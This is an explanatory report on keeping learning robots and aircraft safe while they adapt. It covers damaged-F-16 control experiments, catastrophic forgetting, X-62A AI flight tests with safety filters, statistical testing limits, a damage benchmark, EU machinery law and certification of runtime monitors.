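A damaged aircraft has to adapt in flight. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a Delft master's thesis by Pinto de Moura Leite da Cunha (2026), simulates an F-16 whose elevator loses half its effectiveness. The controller then has to relearn how to follow pitch-rate commands without a model of the damaged aircraft.

The controller multiplies each of four quantities, such as the pitch rate and the accumulated error, by an adjustable number called a gain. The program adds small test signals to the controller's commands, records the response, and fits 18 numbers, including new gains. It does this six times, starting each time from the latest gains. Fifteen seconds of data are enough because there are so few numbers to learn.

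The thesis compares two versions. The first flies with the old gains for the full 15 seconds and calculates all six updates afterwards. The second switches to new gains every 2.5 seconds. Both ended very close to the gains an engineer would calculate from an exact model of the damaged aircraft. However, the first update produced unstable gains in both versions. Only the second version flew with them, and the aircraft's motion grew sharply before later updates brought it back under control.

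Waiting is therefore safer, as long as the old controller can still stabilise the damaged aircraft. It could in this test, but following commands as quickly as before would have required the elevator to move faster than its limits allowed. The adapted controller put less demand on the elevator and took 465 milliseconds to respond to a command instead of 217. With more severe damage, learning became less accurate and eventually failed. The test was also easier than real flight because the aircraft followed linear equations, the controller could measure every state variable, and the program was given the time of the fault.

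Real damage can also change the form of the equations. *Safe online learning for nonlinear dynamical systems using control contraction metrics*, a 2023 thesis from Cranfield University, used wind-tunnel data to simulate an F-16 with six kinds of damage in 40-second flights. Linear approximations were inadequate for three nonlinear changes. Among the controllers tested, a robust one gave a smoother response just after the damage. A two-loop design responded faster than its single-loop version but coped less well with differences in the damage.

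The methods offer very different protection while the robot adapts:

| Method | What controls the robot during the change | What it guarantees during that time |
|---|---|---|
| Online check of the model | The safest action according to the old model | V does not fall at that moment, with probability at least λ |
| Policy that infers conditions | The same policy, with a new estimate of the conditions | Nothing outside its training conditions |
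| Continued learning on the A1 | A policy that is still changing | Nothing |
| Adaptive control | A controller with a few changing numbers | Stability in some designs, if the equations have the right form |
| F-16, updates after 15 seconds | The old controller | Stability, if the old controller can still stabilise the aircraft |
| F-16, updates every 2.5 seconds | A series of new controllers | Nothing, and the first was unstable |

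### Forgetting how to be safe

Learning in new conditions can erase what the robot learned in old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. A neural network uses many of the same adjustable numbers in all conditions, so training on dry ground can overwrite what it learned on wet ground. After a dry month, a rover that had learned to brake early in the rain may have to learn it again near the drop. The A1's learning program does not address this problem. It adapted to each surface separately, starting with an empty replay buffer, and Smith and colleagues left lifelong learning to future work.

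Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting in simulated robots that repeatedly lost and regained legs. One was a two-legged runner with a speed limit, whose body changed every million steps. When it returned to an earlier condition, they compared its reward with what it had earned there before, and expressed the loss as a share of the reward it had gained by learning. Each method had five random seeds:

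| Method | Final reward | Reward forgotten | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no safety limit | 2,079 | 24% | 7,368 |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | 1,536 | 59% | 496 |
| PPO with protection against forgetting | 2,037 | 24% | 6,423 |
| The same, with a penalty for violations | 1,631 | 18% | 393 |

CPO was much safer than ordinary PPO but forgot far more. The protection in the last two rows is called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After each task, the program estimates how important each number θᵢ in the policy was. During later training, it adds the penalty

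Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value, Fᵢ is its importance and λ now sets the strength of the protection. With λ = 2, changing a number by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty if its importance is 10, but only 0.001 if its importance is 0.1. The policy therefore adapts mainly through the numbers that mattered least before.

EWC preserves whatever the old policy did, including its unsafe behavior. Coursey and colleagues tried giving less protection to parameters associated with violations, but this did not reliably improve safety. Safe EWC, the method in the last row, instead subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, which worked much better. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project, also found that Safe EWC forgot less than CPO and was about as safe.

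A robot can forget how to act safely when its task changes, even if the safety rule stays the same. In one experiment, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. CPO's violations jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button, and again when it returned to the button later. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. This is weak evidence that Safe EWC solves the problem, because an arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug.

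A fixed backup controller is worth keeping alongside the learner because it cannot forget. But it can become outdated, as when rain halves the rover's braking. If engineers let the backup learn too, they have to protect it against forgetting.

### Changes that nobody announces

Coursey and colleagues and the Delft thesis assume that the time of a change is known. A rover has to detect changes from noisy measurements. Suppose it measures its braking ten times per second, with a random error in each measurement that has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². If it averages four measurements and raises an alarm when the average is below 0.75 m/s², it detects a fall from 1 to 0.5 m/s² about 99.4% of the time, with a false alarm in about 0.6% of checks on dry ground. But the four measurements take 0.4 seconds, in which a rover moving at 2 m/s covers almost 80 cm. A single measurement would be quicker,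 but with the same threshold it would give a false alarm about 11% of the time.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods intended to keep robots safe as conditions change. Some keep the robot in familiar conditions, and others update the policy as new data arrive. Faster methods infer which conditions the robot is in, and a few try to predict the next change. All but two of the methods reviewed give only soft guarantees, such as a limit on expected cost. The two exceptions require advance knowledge of which states the robot must avoid. Most of the methods also assume that conditions change smoothly, which in practice limits them to slow changes and rules out sudden ones, such as a rover losing a wheel.

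### Adapting when the model is least reliable

A serious objection to all these methods is that a robot has to adapt fastest just after a sudden change, when its model is least reliable and it has the least new data. In Fisac and colleagues' method, the robot retreats first and learns later. But it chooses the safest action using the same model that has just failed its check. If λ has fallen to 0.3, the theorem guarantees only a 30% chance that this action will keep V from falling. The true chance may be much higher, because many model errors do no harm.

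Retreating works best when the problem is confined to one place. The quadrotor could fly away from the fan, but with a damaged rotor it would need a backup that tolerates the damage or adapts very quickly. Real-DRL's teacher, which updates its model as it runs, coped with kicks and a dropped load, and the F-16 needed only 15 seconds to adapt. Faster learning carries its own risk, because the F-16's program needs test signals strong enough to show how the aircraft now responds, but signals that are too strong could push a damaged aircraft out of control.

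Tomashevskiy proposes treating the time a robot takes to adapt as a safety limit in its own right, and knows of no method that does so. For the rover, slower adaptation can mean a longer stopping distance. Suppose drizzle reduces its braking by at most 0.1 m/s² per minute, and its last test measured 1 m/s². If it tests its brakes every minute, it can count on 0.9 m/s² and needs 2²/(2 × 0.9) = 2.2 m to stop from 2 m/s. If it tests them every four minutes, it can count on only 0.6 m/s² and needs 3.3 m. Faster adaptation therefore lets the rover work closer to the drop when conditions change slowly. But if its braking could halve at any moment, it must always keep 4 m clear at 2 m/s, however fast it adapts.

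## What would justify trusting such a robot on a hazardous site?

The people responsible for a hazardous site need evidence that a robot is safe before they send it in. That evidence is hard to produce for a robot that learns online, because its policy may have changed by the time it meets a danger.

### Learned control outside the laboratory

How much evidence is needed to trust a robot depends on who or what controls it. People can operate it remotely, as they did with the robots sent into the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima. A robot can also run a fixed learned policy, which engineers can test in advance. If the policy keeps changing on site, those tests cover only the version the robot arrived with.

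Smith and colleagues' A1 robot learned online on a lawn and a hiking trail. The rover ERNEST learned online on a laboratory slope, but failures in these places did little harm.

Learned control has been tested in much more dangerous conditions on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. In December 2022, four teams uploaded AI agents to it that had previously flown simulated F-16s. The US defence research agency's announcement, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023), reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The agents later flew mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

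Neither account describes a policy that changed during flight. People trained the agents before take-off and revised the software between flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a neural network for live flight within six months, while training in DARPA's dogfighting programme could take years.

In the early flights, the opponents were sometimes simulated. By 2026, an agent had used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

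A safety pilot on board could switch off the AI at any time, but Kohler reports that nobody had to during the dogfights. The teams also began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose encounters. In April 2026, the Air Force tested rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that all the test flights still carry a safety pilot.

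Engineers can also choose when and where to test an aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test on the X-62A or a Learjet. The plan allowed flights only in good visibility and between fixed altitudes that ruled out hitting the ground, and it required every scenario to be simulated first. Engineers can seldom choose conditions so freely on a hazardous site, and a rover cannot carry a safety pilot.

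### A safety filter on a fighter jet

A safety filter could do part of the safety pilot's job. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. Its backup controller makes a 180° turn at constant altitude. At each moment, the program simulates this turn and finds the smallest margin h that the aircraft would have from any of its limits. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

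command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = exp( −β max( 0, h ) )

Here β sets how close to a limit the filter starts to have a noticeable effect. The backup contributes about 14% of the command when βh is 2, 61% when βh is 0.5, and all of it when h is 0. The aircraft therefore changes course gradually, without the sudden switch of a Simplex monitor.

A human pilot flew all 14 tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between those altitudes. This tests the filter harder than ordinary flying does, and it is relevant because a learning policy might also propose bad commands, but the tests did not include a learning policy. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a related filter with a neural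 network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

The flights also exposed an error in the filter's model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. In this model, the g-force on the pilot cannot overshoot the commanded value. Singletary and colleagues therefore limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g, which should have kept the actual force in the same range. In flight, the force exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded with a delay that the model did not fully capture. A pilot can tolerate that, and engineers could allow for it with a margin, but they learned the size of the overshoot by flying. They could not safely measure a rover's overshoot this way at the edge of a cliff, because the first one could destroy the rover.

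### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a robot completes n test runs without a failure. If every run has the same chance p of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, engineers can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For small n, the approximation is poor, so these figures use the exact equation:

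| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Real-DRL's student walking without its teacher |
| 14 | 19% | The filter tests on the X-62A |
| 300 | 1% | – |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Phan and colleagues' simulated pendulum |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | – |

The bound for the X-62A is generous, because the 14 tests covered different limits and were not repeated trials of the same thing.

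One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.6%, and engineers would need 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. Stricter targets require far more testing. If a run takes ten minutes, it takes 500 hours to show that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, and 57 years to show that fewer than one in a million does.

A simulator can complete millions of runs, but these only bound the failure rate in the simulator. If it always models braking as if the robot were on firm ground, a million runs without a failure provide no evidence about how safely the robot brakes on gravel.

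Real runs can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a rover makes 300 clean runs over ten days, and whether it gets stuck depends only on how damp the soil is that day. The team then has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. Thirty runs on 30 kinds of ground could be more informative than 300 on the same slope, although the bound would still apply only to ground similar to the ground sampled.

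### When the policy keeps changing

Online learning breaks the assumption that the failure probability p stays the same. If the policy changes after every run, 300 clean runs test 300 different policies once each. The record can still bound the average risk of those policies at about 1%, but not the risk of the next one.

For example, suppose the first 299 policies never fail, and then an update produces one that fails half the time. That policy has an even chance of completing run 300, which would leave a perfect record. The average risk over the 300 runs is 0.17%, but the next run has a 50% chance of failure if the policy doesn't change. The downward spiral that As and colleagues observed after a change in physics shows that an update can make a good policy much worse.

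Revising software between tests creates the same problem. Kohler reports that the X-62A team made over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights. Even if every flight had gone perfectly, they could not all count as trials of the final version.

One solution is to stop learning at intervals and test the current policy before the robot uses it for dangerous work, but this takes many test runs. Suppose engineers plan to release ten versions and want 95% confidence that all ten fail less than 1% of the time. They can split the permitted 5% error equally, which leaves 0.5% for each version. Each version then needs about 530 runs without a failure instead of 300, or 5,300 in total. At ten minutes per run, that is 37 days of continuous testing, and the robot could not adapt on site between tests.

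A better option is to keep the safety filter fixed and test it with many different policies, including untrained ones and ones that try to break the limits. The test results then remain relevant after the policy changes. But the filter's failure rate depends on which actions the policies propose. A filter might stop every random command and still miss a rare sequence that leads a rover onto soft ground. If that sequence also earns a high reward, learning will make it more common. Engineers need to test the filter with policies trained to defeat it, as the X-62A's pilot tried to do.

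The policy also matters, because one that needs fewer interventions gives the filter fewer chances to fail. Penalising interventions during training, as in Hamilton and colleagues' docking task, could therefore make the whole system safer without any change to the filter.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers compare safe learning methods on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with agreed measures of success. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, gives simulated robots a cost for collisions or getting too close to obstacles. Its tasks are mainly navigation and simple control, according to *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026). Such a benchmark is well suited to comparing how well methods keep to a cost budget. But the cost is an abstract number chosen for the task, and two collisions with the same cost might do very different amounts of damage to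 a real robot.

OopsieVerse tries to measure the damage itself. Each object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100, which falls when it suffers excessive force, heat, cold or contact with liquid. For forces, the damage at each step is

d = Λ max( 0, αF₁ + βF₂ − E )

F₁ is the contact force in line with the object's acceleration, as in an impact, and F₂ is the remaining force, as when something squeezes it. α and β weight the two forces. This β is unrelated to the X-62A's filter. E is the load the object can withstand, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond it. If an egg can withstand a load of 10, Λ is 2 and the load reaches 12, the egg loses 4 points of health at that step. The loss is permanent, so repeated small impacts add up.

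The benchmark has 32 household tasks in two simulators. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, without training it further for these tasks. Some of the results were:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
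| Move an object from a counter to a microwave | 20% | 20% |

The paper reports 30 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 runs better. Either way, the gap is large enough to show that a high success rate doesn't rule out a lot of damage.

They also transferred policies for shelving a cereal box and pouring water to a real robot arm. A policy trained on demonstrations that included damaging ones behaved unsafely in 15 of 20 trials, for example by spilling water on a laptop. When they removed the damaging demonstrations from a larger set, the number fell to 3. This is good evidence that simulated damage can help engineers train a safer policy. However, 3 failures in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 34%.

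OopsieVerse's damage formulas are approximations, and someone has to set the limits for each object. Only one of its two simulators covers heat and liquids. Because it is a household benchmark, it contains no collapsing floors or loose Martian soil. Any benchmark can score only the dangers its designers included, and a robot on an unfamiliar site may meet one they did not think of.

### What European law requires

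From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will apply to machinery sold or put into service in the EU. It covers "self-evolving behaviour", which its definitions do not explain. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term can include models that stopped learning before deployment, because their behaviour still came from machine learning. If regulators accept this reading, freezing a robot's policy will not exempt it from the rules on self-evolving behaviour.

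The strictest procedure applies when the self-evolving part performs a safety function, such as preventing a collision with a person. An independent body must then assess that part, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A learned filter like FAITH's would probably fall into this category if it protected people from a humanoid. A learning policy behind a fixed, hand-written filter probably would not, provided that safety does not depend on the policy. The law therefore gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the learning policy separate from the safety filter.

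Other requirements apply to self-evolving machinery more broadly:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the behaviour is intended to evolve.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
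- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

These rules allow online learning but limit safe-set expansion. A robot could enlarge its working area if the manufacturer had defined the largest permitted area in advance and assessed the risks throughout it, but it could hardly add ground that nobody had considered. The requirement for correction "at all times" would also be hard to meet in a tunnel or collapsed building where the radio link fails, unless an onboard system can make the correction.

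Many hazardous sites fall partly or wholly outside the regulation. It excludes machinery for nuclear installations where compliance might undermine nuclear safety, as well as military machinery, seagoing vessels and mobile offshore units, and most means of transport by air. It also excludes machinery built for temporary use in research laboratories, so a legal laboratory trial does not show that the same robot could be sold. The regulation is mainly meant to protect people, so a robot that destroys itself in an empty building may be an expensive failure but not the main kind of harm the regulation is meant to prevent.

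The rules for AI in machinery are still changing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). These will include requirements from the AI Act on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), both of which matter for a robot whose behaviour changes after it is sold.

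Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that workers will lack AI-specific protection until then. The general safety requirements still apply. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the AI Act's rules for AI built into products will not apply until the same date, so the delay is not unique to machinery. But if the Commission is late, the gap for machinery will last longer.

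### Certifying the monitor instead of the learner

The aircraft standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use runtime assurance to keep a complex function within safe bounds. The same approach suits a learning robot because engineers can certify two fixed programs, a Simplex monitor and its backup controller, instead of showing that every policy the learner might produce is safe. The safety proof then holds whatever the learner outputs.

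The learner must also be unable to interfere with the monitor. Nesti and colleagues point out that neural networks usually run on large software frameworks and general-purpose operating systems, which were not built to safety-critical standards and offer many openings for attackers. They therefore run the monitor and their backup in a protected part of the computer, which also controls the sensors and motors. If the learner's software crashes or an attacker takes it over, the monitor can switch to the backup. The EU regulation similarly requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software from accidental or deliberate corruption.

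For a rover on mapped ground, engineers could make a reasonable case for trusting it by measuring the weakest braking on each type of soil, proving that the monitor leaves enough room to stop, and testing the real rover with policies trained to drive it over the edge. Online learning could then change how the rover drives without affecting the evidence that it will stop in time.

The case for trusting the robot is weaker when engineers cannot describe the danger. Nesti and colleagues note that every application needs its own switching rule, and that it can be difficult to write equations covering all the unsafe situations a robot might meet. A monitor that checks only speed and distance would let a robot walk onto a cracked floor, because it has no rule about cracks. Formal verification would not fix this, because it only proves that the program follows the rules it already has.

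The monitor and learner may also depend on the same sensors. If dust hides a drop from the rover's only depth camera, the monitor will treat the space ahead as solid ground, no matter how carefully engineers have checked its code. A second type of sensor, such as a probe that touches the ground ahead, would help only if dust or damage is unlikely to disable both sensors.

Certifying the monitor also doesn't show that the robot can do its job. A search robot whose backup controller stops it at every doorway may meet all its safety requirements without finding anyone. That failure can endanger people too, if rescuers were counting on the robot to reach them. Engineers would still have to test how often the learned policy completes the task, and those results become less reliable each time the policy changes.
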